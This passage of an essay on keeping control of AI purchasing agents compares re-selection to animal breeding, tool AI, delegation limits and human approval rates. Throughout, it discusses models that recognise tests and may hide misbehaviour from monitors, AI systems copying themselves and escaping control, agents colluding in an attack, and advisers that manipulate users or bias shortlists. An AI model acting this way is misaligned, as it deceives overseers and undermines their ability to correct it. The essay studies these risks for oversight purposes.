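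Testers can also conceal which runs are tests, as the West Virginia researchers did by driving on public roads. The manager could give her agent live quotes for a fortnight while a clerk holds back its orders, and the agent would have little evidence of a test until suppliers failed to respond. She could also make ordinary business look more like a test, which raises $f$ in the formula and narrows the gap just as lowering $h$ does. The weakness of relying on this, as OpenAI's post on metagaming explains, is that a model that behaves well because it thinks someone is checking may misbehave wherever it believes, rightly or wrongly, that nobody is.

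The closest anyone has come to measuring $b$ directly is to suppress a model's internal representation of being tested, as Anthropic did. If the suppression really worked and the model behaves no worse, its good results probably don't depend on recognising the test. OpenAI warns that training a model to stop thinking about tests could instead teach it to avoid detection, and that nobody could confirm the training had worked without a trusted way to tell whether the model had stopped thinking about tests or learned to hide it.

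METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. OpenAI had detected the misbehaviour and told METR about it, which suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. But METR said it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR doesn't think a traditional test before release can settle whether they have, since that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

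## Whether choosing repeatedly restores control

If no test before release can settle how an agent will behave, the manager can put one to work, watch what it does and decide every quarter whether to keep it. She then learns how it handles real suppliers. She also contributes more information to the selection, since choosing once from 1,024 agents supplies at most ten bits, while doing so every quarter for ten years supplies up to 400. She can use what she observes to correct her next choice, but this doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

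For thousands of years, breeders have repeatedly chosen which animals to breed. A sheepdog decides for itself which way to run, but shepherds reliably get dogs that herd sheep without eating them.

### Are AI systems domesticated?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution will probably work against people. His argument has three premises:

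1. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, some variants leave more copies than others, and copies resemble their originals. (The biologist Richard Lewontin proposed these conditions.)
2. AI development in a competitive economy meets all three, because developers make many different systems and copy the features of those that succeed.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfish traits. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives, and these probably won't hold between people and very advanced AI systems.

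Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish, in the sense that they spread at others' expense, as cuckoos do, whether or not they intend to.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object to the step from the second premise to the third. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so breeding meets them just as well as survival in the wild. But when people decide which animals reproduce, they spread the traits they want. Many dog breeders wanted obedience, and they often didn't breed dogs that bit people. People also decide which AI systems to copy, release and discard, and they will presumably try to weed out selfish or deceitful ones. Boudry and Friederich therefore see no compelling reason to expect this kind of selection to produce selfish AI, even in a fiercely competitive market.

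Hendrycks could reply that a selfish agent might work out what its selectors want and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent that understood its situation would do this, but they say the pretence can't explain how selection made the agent selfish, because it was selfish already. For selection to have made it selfish, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers ever selecting effectively against selfishness.

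This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, whose argument depends on evolution producing the selfishness. But it doesn't help a chooser much, because an agent that deceives her is just as hard to control if its motives didn't come from evolution. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule out catastrophes of that kind. A lineage can also evade its selector without any selfish motive, as Ofria's digital organisms did when they stopped copying themselves during his tests.

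They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". In their usage, AI systems are domesticated while people control their reproduction, and go feral if they start copying themselves without supervision. A weapon that an army breeds to be as lethal as possible would therefore be fully domesticated. The American Bully XL, a dog that sometimes endangers even its owner, is fully domesticated too.

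Competition between sellers doesn't have to make a technology more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because of regulation and partly because a crash could ruin an airline's reputation. But crashes are hard to hide, and investigators study them thoroughly. Passengers would have had less influence on safety if they couldn't tell which airlines had crashes.

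### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), a longer warning about AI that evolves, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. This is nearly the distinction between domesticated and feral. The two sides also agree that breeding is safer and that nobody should release self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

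There is disagreement about whether breeding AI systems will stay safe. Farmers have selected cows for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow escape, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help an AI system escape. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, selection for intelligence will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control.

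Boudry replied in a commentary, which the journal published in July, and in a longer essay. He points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that programmers have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades without making them harder to control. This shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a wish to dominate. The chess example is weaker evidence about agents with bank accounts and internet access, because a chess program can only move pieces, however well it plays.

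A second dispute is about who the breeder is. Once a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of users can copy and alter it, and Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry answers that countless farmers bred medieval crops with no central plan, and that selection by many people with different tastes is still not blind. He is right, but that doesn't mean any of those people controlled the result. On the Living Image Project, voters chose every parent, but no single voter could steer the pictures. Similarly, a company may select its model for docility, and a user may then select a copy for evading filters. Boudry grants this and blames the user, which seems fair, but the company has still lost control of the copy.

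They also disagree about current research such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests the new version on programming problems. Müller and colleagues think such systems are becoming more like an ecosystem, while Boudry compares the process to breeding, because people chose the programming problems used to select which agents to rewrite.

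Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say in *Reply to Boudry* that people will inevitably have to judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour, and that this limits testing for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always worked this way, selecting dogs for millennia without knowing anything about genes.

That is true, but a breeder who judges only by appearance and performance can recover from a bad potato, while an AI failure might be too large to recover from. American breeders released the Lenape potato in 1967, and it made excellent crisps. They withdrew it in 1970, after tests found that it contained too much of a natural toxin.

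Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments without explicit prompting, and have exploited weaknesses in other computers to do so. They acknowledge that evolution didn't cause this self-copying, but think it could allow a transition to an ecosystem. They therefore want regulation now, on the precautionary principle that uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm may be irreversible. Boudry thinks that principle ignores what people lose by going without a technology, though he supports the specific ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say regulators need measurable thresholds to tell when a system is evolvable enough to need such controls. Without them, Boudry and his critics can disagree about which scenario the same program belongs to.

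### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes in the Soviet Union for tameness towards people, beginning with 100 females and 30 males from a fur farm. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported forty years of results in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. About 20% of the females and at most 5% of the males went on to breed.

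By the tenth generation, 18% of pups were in the tamest class, whose members whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. That share rose to 35% by the twentieth generation and 70 to 80% by the late 1990s.

Breeders can roughly predict this kind of response. If the chosen parents score $S$ above the population's average, and a share $h^2$ of the variation in the trait is heritable, then their offspring will on average score

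$$R = h^2 S$$

above it. Trut put the heritable share at about 35%, so parents two points tamer than average would have pups about 0.7 points tamer. Belyaev didn't need to know which genes were responsible. He only had to keep choosing.

The tame foxes also changed in ways for which nobody had selected:

| Trait | Tame foxes with it, per 100,000 | Other farm foxes with it, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
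| White star on the forehead | 12,400 | 710 |
| Tail curled in a circle | 9,400 | 830 |
| Short tail | 140 | 2 |

Some of these traits may be older than the experiment. Kathryn Lord and colleagues argued in 2020 that the foxes descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, where breeders had already produced spotted and friendly foxes. It is therefore unclear how many of the changes came from selecting for tameness, and chance may have spread others in a small population. Either way, Belyaev hadn't chosen them. The experiment also never achieved a second litter each year, which fur farmers would have welcomed. A few vixens mated out of season, but none of the pups from those matings lived to adulthood.

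Belyaev's fox experiment supports Boudry and Friederich on the main point, since a breeder who selects directly for docility can get it. It doesn't show whether docility would have followed if Belyaev had selected for cunning instead. Docility was also unusually easy to judge, because the staff fed and handled the foxes throughout their lives, and a fox that was friendly only during the monthly test would eventually have bitten someone.

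### Hens chosen by the cage

Egg farms often keep several hens in a cage, where they peck one another, sometimes to death. If farms breed from the hens that lay the most to get more eggs, some of the hens they choose may lay more because they bully their neighbours.

Let $a_i$ be the number of eggs hen $i$ would lay if her cage mates had no effect on her, and let $b_i$ be the change she causes in each cage mate's laying. In a cage of $n$ hens, she lays

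$$a_i + \sum_{j \ne i} b_j$$

Her own record includes the harm that the others do to her, but not the harm she does to them. The cage's total includes both:

$$\sum_i \bigl(a_i + (n-1)\,b_i\bigr)$$

Suppose a bully hen can lay 280 eggs a year but reduces each cage mate's output by 25, while a peaceful hen can lay 250 and doesn't affect the others. In a cage of one bully and eight peaceful hens, the bully lays 280 and each of the others lays 225, so a breeder who compares individual records will pick the bully. If he then fills a cage with nine hens like her, each will lay only $280 - 8 \times 25 = 80$.

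William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, selected whole cages instead. In an experiment he published in 1996, he housed the daughters of each father together, left their beaks untrimmed, and kept or rejected each family according to how the group did. Deaths over a year fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the third, and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237 over the experiment. Changed conditions may explain some of the sudden fall in deaths, since his unselected comparison birds lived one to a cage. But Muir and James Craig later put his hens and a commercial strain, bred largely on individual performance, into cages of 12. About 20% of his hens died, compared with about 89% of the commercial hens.

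Both methods give the breeder a lot of influence over the next generation, but only one produces hens that do well as a group. The manager could make the same mistake if each department in her company had its own purchasing agent and she copied whichever agent got the lowest prices. That agent might have got them by reserving all of a supplier's cheap stock before the other departments' agents could order any. She would do better to compare whole sets of agents by the company's total spending.

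### Punishing the past or choosing for the future

Voters also choose repeatedly, and James Fearon's "Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians" (1999) distinguishes two things they might be doing. They might be sanctioning, or voting out anyone who performs badly so that politicians will behave well to keep their jobs. They might instead be selecting, or using a politician's record to judge who will be more competent and honest next term.

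A voter would like both to punish bad performance and to select good politicians, but Fearon shows that these goals conflict. If all politicians were alike, she would lose nothing by voting out one who performed badly, since the replacement would be no worse. Once candidates differ even slightly in ways she can detect, she does better to vote for whoever looks best for the next term, because her vote can't change the last one. A politician who knows this has less reason to fear being punished for bad performance. Fearon thinks that voters mostly try to select good politicians. He points out that many of them like term limits, which would make little sense if only the next election kept politicians honest.

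Selection can still discourage bad behaviour, because a bad politician may imitate a good one to win again. But he has no reason to keep imitating one in his last term.

A purchasing agent with fixed weights may have no stake in keeping its job, so the manager's reviews mostly work by selection. How much they tell her depends on how differently good and bad agents behave during them. Suppose 80% of agents are good, and that a good agent meets its targets in 90% of quarters and a bad one in 50%. After an agent has met them four times in a row, the probability that it is good is

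$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9^4}{0.8 \times 0.9^4 + 0.2 \times 0.5^4} \approx 0.98$$

If bad agents also meet the targets 90% of the time, the probability stays at 80% however many quarters she waits. Bad agents might meet the targets by imitating good ones, or because the targets don't cover the contracts they mishandle.

### What re-selection requires

Suppose a bad agent makes $\lambda$ serious mistakes a day, each costing $L$. The manager notices a share $d$ of them, so on average she has to wait for $1/d$ mistakes before she sees one. She then needs $T$ days to investigate and replace the agent, during which it makes another $\lambda T$. If she can recover a share $r$ of each loss, the agent costs her on average

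$$(1-r)\,L\left(\frac{1}{d} + \lambda T\right)$$

before it goes. With a mistake every ten days, one in four noticed and 30 days to replace the agent, that comes to $4 + 3 = 7$ mistakes. If each costs 10, in thousands of dollars, and she recovers half, she loses 35. If only one agent in four is good, she will go through three bad ones on average and lose 105 before she finds a good one. After that she has the agent she wanted, even though she couldn't have picked it out at the start.

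So re-selection can give her control over how her company usually buys, though with drawbacks, when four conditions hold. Faults have to become visible, or $d$ is zero and she never replaces an agent. They have to become visible while there are still decisions left to improve. Their effects have to be reversible or small enough to survive. And she has to keep the power to replace the agent. As with any other choice, there also has to be a good agent among the candidates.

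Even if a manager can repeatedly choose a new agent, the agent still decides each contract as it comes. Choosing again changes only how later contracts are handled, so it helps most with situations that recur. If the company receives a three-year offer only once in its history, the manager learns how her agent handles such offers only after it has bound her to one.

The most dangerous faults may violate several conditions at once. An agent that makes one ruinous mistake every ten years on average will probably either pass 40 quarterly reviews or end the company before one of them. Müller and colleagues' point about rare failures is stronger here than Boudry's comparison with dogs, because no single dog could do enough damage to stop breeders from ever trying again.

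The power to replace an agent can also weaken without anyone taking it away. After three years, the purchasing agent may be the company's only source of information on which suppliers will deliver at short notice. If switching would cost 200, the manager has no financial reason to replace an agent whose faults will cost her 150. Keeping a second agent in partial use would cost money every year but make the first easier to replace. In Queensland, the people who released the cane toads could not replace them, however much they spent.

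Visibility can get worse from one generation to the next, too. Say 70 agents in a hundred are sound, 25 have faults the manager can see, and five have faults she can't. Removing the 25 leaves five bad agents among 75, or about 7%, and further reviews of the same kind won't reduce that. Now suppose the developer breeds new agents from those that reported the largest savings, and the hidden fault inflates the reports, giving faulty agents 20% more descendants than sound ones. After 15 generations, for every 70 sound agents there will be

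$$5 \times 1.2^{15} \approx 77$$

faulty ones. Boudry and Friederich knew of no compelling reason to expect such a gradual build-up. The sum gives conditions under which it would happen: the fault has to raise the score, pass to descendants and stay out of sight.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research goes further and claims that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for escape. But imperfect control selects for escape only when escaping leads to more descendants. Antibiotics meet this condition, because resistant bacteria multiply while the others die. Farm fences mostly don't, because the hens that get out usually leave fewer descendants than those that stay in.

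### Rewarding only the task

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, November 2026) models what happens when selectors reward finished work and ignore how agents did it. In the model, many copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to share a document with someone who may not have permission to see it. The environment then rewards one action, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves $m$ copies in the next generation, and the others leave none.

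Let $p$ be how often the environment rewards completing the task, and $f$ the share of copies that complete it. The population's long-run growth rate is

$$p \ln(mf) + (1-p)\ln\bigl(m(1-f)\bigr)$$

This is highest when its slope in $f$ is zero, so that

$$\frac{p}{f} = \frac{1-p}{1-f}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad f = p$$

If the environment rewards doing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%, the fastest-growing population has 80% of its copies do the task and 20% follow the rule. A population whose copies always do the task dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule, which happens in the fifth generation on average.

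A sandbox that checks only whether the agent finished the task has $p = 1$, so the formula favours $f = 1$. Selection acts only on what agents do, so it pushes them towards always doing the task, whatever objectives their designers gave them. By Boudry's definition this is still domestication, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine, because people built the sandbox and chose the score. The breeders fully control which agents reproduce, but still get agents that ignore the rule.

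Moving the agents into ordinary use may not correct this. Extinction in the model depends on all the copies facing the same verdict at once. Brennan and colleagues note that if each copy were judged separately, for example by its own customer, always doing the task would be the best policy even when the environment rewarded it only 80% of the time. The 20% of customers whose rule was broken would drop their copies, and the population would keep growing on the business of the rest. Each customer could replace her agent, but those who wanted the rule followed would have little influence on how the next generation behaved.

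The model also covers agents that learn from the people who reward them. Such an agent gradually learns the trade-offs those people make, but later training in a task-only sandbox can weaken what it learned. If the agent doesn't forget its experience with people, having more of it makes this weakening take longer. A built-in prohibition can't weaken at all, but it also can't adapt if it turns out to be a mistake.

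Brennan and colleagues apply the model to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents' only measure of success was capturing a hidden string of text from a target program. They say the incident doesn't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour. Their experiments used small neural networks, and real training seldom has such all-or-nothing results. The warning still applies to the manager, because if she keeps or replaces agents only by how much money they save, she too is selecting them by a single measure of success.

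### Holding back a bad model

Suppose an AI developer finds in internal tests that its new model doesn't reliably stay within its permissions, and cancels the release.

The veto works, at least in protecting the public. The developer saw the fault before release and withheld the model. Refusing is easier if an earlier model is already on sale, because the developer then faces a delay rather than the loss of its main product. A company with nothing else to sell might judge the same test results more leniently.

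But the developer may keep the base model, the version from before the later rounds of training, and train it again. Potato breeders did something similar with the Lenape, which they kept using as a parent after they withdrew it. Atlantic, a popular potato for making crisps, is one of its offspring. That was sensible, because the Lenape had valuable traits and breeders could measure the toxin in each new variety. The developer would also have good reasons to keep an expensive model, especially if the fault came from later training.

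But the developer has no equally direct way to measure whether a model will stay within its permissions. Further training might teach the next version to respect them generally, or only in the kinds of test that its predecessor failed. To tell the difference, the developer would need evidence not used in the training, such as tests from outside the company or records of the model's conduct in closely supervised work.

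## Having AI systems produce designs for people to choose

The manager could avoid many of these difficulties by never using an agent. She could have AI systems write purchasing plans, contracts and small programs, then choose among them herself and have her staff or ordinary software carry out her choices. Several researchers have proposed something like this as a general way to use powerful AI. She would again be choosing among finished designs instead of agents, so she should have the kind of control NASA's engineers had, provided she can judge the designs.

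### Software that only makes suggestions

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised a plan to work out safe goals for a superintelligent agent and then switch it on. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the best-qualified people had checked the safety argument, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

He preferred what he called a tool, and his example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. The tool then displays that action, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, while the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out, they can build a system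 without the second step.

The post *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. If the AI is a tool, somebody reads the plans before anything happens.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* argues that "show me the plan" hides the difficult problem of how the program chooses what to tell the user. That choice depends on how it scores explanations. Suppose it scores them by how accurate the user's beliefs become. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program answers that he will certainly die soon. He gives up and dies, so the prediction is accurate and the disease is gone at no cost. If the program instead scores explanations by how good the outcome is, it may tell the user something false because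 believing it will lead to a better outcome.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, has a partial answer. Suppose a plan will save the manager 100 if she follows it. An honest description persuades her 60% of the time and an exaggerated one 95%. An adviser scored on results can expect

$$0.60 \times 100 = 60 \quad \text{or} \quad 0.95 \times 100 = 95$$

so it does better by exaggerating. An adviser scored on what would happen *if* she followed the plan gets 100 either way and gains nothing by manipulating her. It may still be wrong about the 100. Drexler also warns that companies competing for customers may end up selling whatever advice people find most appealing, which is roughly what training on users' ratings encourages.

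### Competing plans and limited jobs

In the same report, Drexler argues that people could get very general abilities from many AI services with limited tasks, without building one agent to do everything. For engineering, a system would discuss what the client wants, turn that into a technical specification, generate and simulate candidates, and report on the best. NASA's antenna program did the generating and simulating. Cancer research could similarly be divided among separate systems that model cells, design experiments and compare research proposals, while regulators and ethics committees kept the powers they have now. This would avoid the risk of a single agent, told to cure cancer, kidnapping test subjects.

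In a later essay on what he calls open agencies, Drexler divides the work further. Several models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose with the critics' help, and agents carry out the chosen plan in small pieces with budgets and deadlines. The arrangement still uses agents, but they have narrower jobs, and somebody has read the plan that connects their tasks.

Models meant to check one another might cooperate instead. In his more recent synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler replies that proposers, critics and monitors would have opposed roles and different training, so people could trust the arrangement without fully trusting any part of it. This is plausible if the parts are different enough, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes without colluding, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. OpenAI's supposedly isolated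 agents did cooperate in the attack on Hugging Face, although their tasks were similar, not opposed.

### A model that estimates and a product with a proof

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would try to explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would use them to answer questions, averaging over the theories according to how probable each is. If $T$ stands for a theory and $D$ for the data, the probability that action $a$ does harm is

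$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)$$

Suppose a manager learns that a supplier has filed its accounts late. One theory, with 90% probability, is that a clerk was careless, in which case the supplier has a 1% chance of failing. The other, with 10% probability, is that the firm is in trouble, in which case the chance is 40%. The weighted average is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.049$, nearly five times the estimate the manager would get from the more likely theory alone.

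Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action when the estimated risk is too high. People who use it this way are still choosing an agent, plus a second system that can stop it, rather than replacing the agent.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David "davidad" Dalrymple and colleagues, asks for a proof instead of an estimate. The approach has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the product affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof, or a proven bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check. For a product $c$, world model $W$ and specification $\varphi$, the bound has the form

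$$P_W(\varphi \text{ fails} \mid c) \le \varepsilon$$

The product can be an agent. The manager might get a proof that her agent will never commit more than £50,000 at once, because all its commitments pass through the company's own payment system, where a simple program can add them up. She is much less likely to get a proof that the agent will never sign a foolish contract.

| Proposal | What a person inspects | What existed by 2026 |
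|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Ranked options, with reasons and likely effects | Route planners, and chatbots that people use only for advice |
| Open agencies | Competing plans, criticisms of them, and later progress reports | Systems that combine several models, and coding agents that can write a plan and wait for approval |
| Scientist AI | Probabilities and the theories behind them | Research at LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio launched in 2025; no full system is publicly known |
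| Guaranteed safe AI | The world model and the specification, while a computer checks the proof | Proofs about ordinary programs and small networks, and a £59 million British research programme |

Weak versions of the first two are already ordinary products. Nobody has publicly shown that either of the other two works on a task as open-ended as purchasing.

### When step four fails

Suppose the manager wants to cut the company's paper bill by 15% by the end of June. An AI system writes her this plan:

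1. Add up last year's paper orders.
2. Ask six approved suppliers for quotes.
3. Buy a trial pallet from the cheapest and test it in the office printers.
4. Give the present supplier 30 days' notice.
5. Sign a one-year contract with the new supplier.
6. Change the supplier's details in the ordering system.
7. Use up the old stock.
8. Take the first delivery.
9. Pay the old supplier's last invoice.
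10. Compare the new bill with last year's.

The manager approves the plan and gives it to a clerk. At step four, the current supplier writes back that its contract requires six months' notice. The plan has no instruction for that, so the clerk stops and tells the manager. The company has bought one pallet of paper and signed nothing. She can wait, offer to pay to end the contract early, or drop the idea.

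Suppose she had instead approved an agent and told it to cut the bill by 15% by the end of June. The agent gets the same letter and looks for another way. It might negotiate an early exit, as she might have done herself. It might sign the new contract anyway, leaving the company paying two suppliers until the autumn. It might search old delivery notes for a pretext to accuse the current supplier of breach, or it might order less paper. She has neither approved nor ruled out any of these actions.

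The plan gives her more control partly because of how the AI system wrote it. If step four had read "get out of the present contract", the clerk would have been improvising too, and by approving the plan she would have delegated the decision to him. The order of the steps also matters, because if step five had come before step four, stopping between them would have left the company bound to two suppliers. So she needs to check what position the company would be in if the plan stopped after each step. Some plans, such as one for a surgical operation, have no good stopping point.

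Plans also stop often. If each step works as written 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, all ten work with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Four plans in ten will come back to her, so she could ask for a fallback at every step. If each fallback also works 95% of the time, both options at a step fail with probability $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, and the whole plan succeeds with probability $0.9975^{10} \approx 0.975$.

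A ten-step plan with one fallback for each step has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible routes. If every fallback leaves the company in the same position as the original step, the person approving the plan only has to read twenty instructions. Otherwise, what makes sense at step eight may depend on what happened at steps two, four and five. A plan with enough fallbacks is a policy, and the more fallbacks she approves without working out where they lead, the more she delegates.

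### Permission within limits

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, describe a compromise they call a delegation envelope, a set of actions that someone approves in advance. In their example, an agent rebooks an employee's flight after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It can also hold a seat and release it later. It must refer any international trip to a person.

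With an envelope, the manager could set limits and let the agent decide what to do within them. For example, the agent could respond to the letter about six months' notice by offering up to £500 for an early exit, but it could not sign a second contract.

Armesto and Kolb point out that limits on single actions aren't enough. A company may let an employee draft payments and approve them, but forbid her to approve a payment she drafted. An agent that can spend up to £500 at a time can spend £6,000 in twelve payments. The envelope therefore has to cover sequences of actions, which are much harder to list than single actions. Their paper is a conceptual framework and doesn't test how well such envelopes work.

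### Will anyone settle for plans?

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools will lose to agents in the market. People don't want advice about a route, he says, they want to arrive without driving. A person who has to approve each step also limits how fast everything else can go. If approval takes a share $s$ of the total time, then even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most

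$$\frac{1}{s}$$

In high-speed trading, a person who accounts for half the delay limits the gain to a factor of two, and a rival that doesn't wait for a person will win. But suppose the paper plan would have taken the manager's staff 38 hours to write and takes her two hours to read. Her share of the total time, $s$, is then 0.05, so she can get the work done up to twenty times faster while still approving the plan herself. The objection is therefore strongest where decisions are quick and numerous, like the agent's 2,000 quotes a day, and much weaker where most of the work goes into preparing a few large decisions.

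Drexler makes a similar distinction between tactical and strategic decisions. He expects machines to control missile defences, where seconds matter, but thinks leaders will keep the big decisions, since an AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options. He notes that leaders can approve a strategy in advance that includes very fast responses. Such a strategy is also a policy, however, and leaders control the responses only as far as they understand the policy.

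Besides the argument from speed, Branwen gives one from "advanced chess", where people play with computer help. At first, the humans chose most of the moves. By about 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting mistakes the opposing human had made. If the same happens in purchasing, the manager's choices will make the results worse. However, chess players all want to win. If the manager picks a more expensive plan because she wants to buy from local firms, an AI that overrules her hasn't improved the result.

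He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn more than one that can't, and an agent can do whatever a tool does by declining to act. This seems right, but many of those choices can stay inside the design process, as they did when AlphaEvolve searched for its readable scheduling rule. The problem is experiments that reach the outside world, as OpenAI's tests did in July 2026, because a company that asks only for designs may still be running an agent to get them.

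Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI. Yudkowsky replied that most software already acts without asking, as when a computer reallocates memory or a car adjusts its fuel mix. By 2026 the large AI companies were all selling agents, but people had adopted them unevenly. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that software engineering made up about half of the agent activity it saw from its business customers. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic used its own model to make these judgements and could see only its own customers. Still, the figures suggest that people first gave agents work they could check and undo.

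Some people will build agents to gain power even if tools would serve most users well. Karnofsky argued that anyone so reckless wouldn't use a theory of safe goals either, so security measures have to prevent the launch of such agents. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* likewise proposes that people refuse to build uncontrollable superintelligence and keep AI as a human tool. Both proposals depend on governments or companies agreeing to hold back. A better tool can reduce what they give up by doing so, but it can't make them agree.

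### Whoever writes the shortlist

Suppose there are 200 reasonable ways to buy the company's paper and the AI system shows the manager five. Picking one of 200 takes about 7.6 bits of information. The manager supplies 2.3 bits by choosing among the five, and the system supplies the other 5.3 by choosing which five to show her. If 20 of the 200 plans use local suppliers and none of those 20 is shown, she may never learn that using a local supplier was an option.

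de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, call this selection power. In their definition it covers which options a system generates, which of those it shows, and how it describes them. A system can follow every rule about its actions, explain itself fully and still steer the outcome by leaving things out.

Their remedy takes most of that power away from the AI. A fixed program, which the AI can't influence, assembles more candidates than needed. The AI scores each one and has to write arguments for and against it. A second fixed program removes candidates that break a rule, keeps a varied set, and draws the shortlist by a weighted lottery. Someone commits to the lottery's random numbers before the scoring and reveals them afterwards, so the AI can't adjust its scores to suit them.

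De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested this arrangement on 15 simulated financial tasks, with an attacker that tried to bias the shortlist. With every safeguard on, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time. Shuffling the options defeated every attempt to exploit their order. But across all the versions tested, an attacker that exaggerated the differences between scores succeeded in 83% of attempts, and the same candidates kept reappearing on the shortlists. The researchers say they aimed to stop the AI from guaranteeing a result, not to make every option equally likely. They mostly compared versions with one safeguard switched off at a time, so the results don't show how much better the whole arrangement is than an ordinary shortlist.

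A fixed program can assemble candidates from a catalogue, but nobody has a catalogue of good ten-step plans. To get candidate plans, the manager can ask several systems from different developers, or ask a specific question, such as what the best plan using only local firms would cost. Asking a specific question works well if she already knows what she might be missing.

Shortlists can also go wrong collectively, because people who each see and approve their own option can together produce a result that none of them chose. Branwen notes that drivers who follow route planners can make traffic worse for everyone. Suppose 4,000 drivers can take either of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes $n/100$ minutes when $n$ cars use it, and a wide one that always takes 45. The drivers split evenly and each needs $20 + 45 = 65$ minutes. Then an app finds a back street that lets them take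 both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. Each driver does better by using it, so they all take it, and the trip then takes $40 + 40 = 80$ minutes. A driver who went back to an old route alone would need 85.

### Approving without reading

All these proposals rely on people examining what they approve. Branwen expects people to check less as they come to trust a tool, until they follow it without thinking. They would still formally make the decisions, but the AI would hold the real authority.

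In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug-safety warnings from their computers. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. If a share $p$ of requests is bad, and a reviewer catches a share $d$ of those and approves all the rest, her approval rate is

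$$1 - pd$$

A reviewer who approves 93% of requests could be catching every bad one, if 7% are bad, or only about a third of them, if 20% are bad. To find out which, someone would have to plant bad requests and count how many the reviewer approves.

According to Anthropic's February report, new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This may be a better use of their attention, although they catch some mistakes only after the agent has made them.

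Anthropic also began offering a second model that reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real cases where the agent had overstepped. A tired person might well miss more, but a user who turns on the second model has chosen another system to decide for her which actions to allow.

The manager could instead approve fewer, larger proposals. She is more likely to read one ten-step plan carefully than 500 separate requests, especially if a critic has marked the two steps most likely to cause trouble.

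### Proofs about the wrong world

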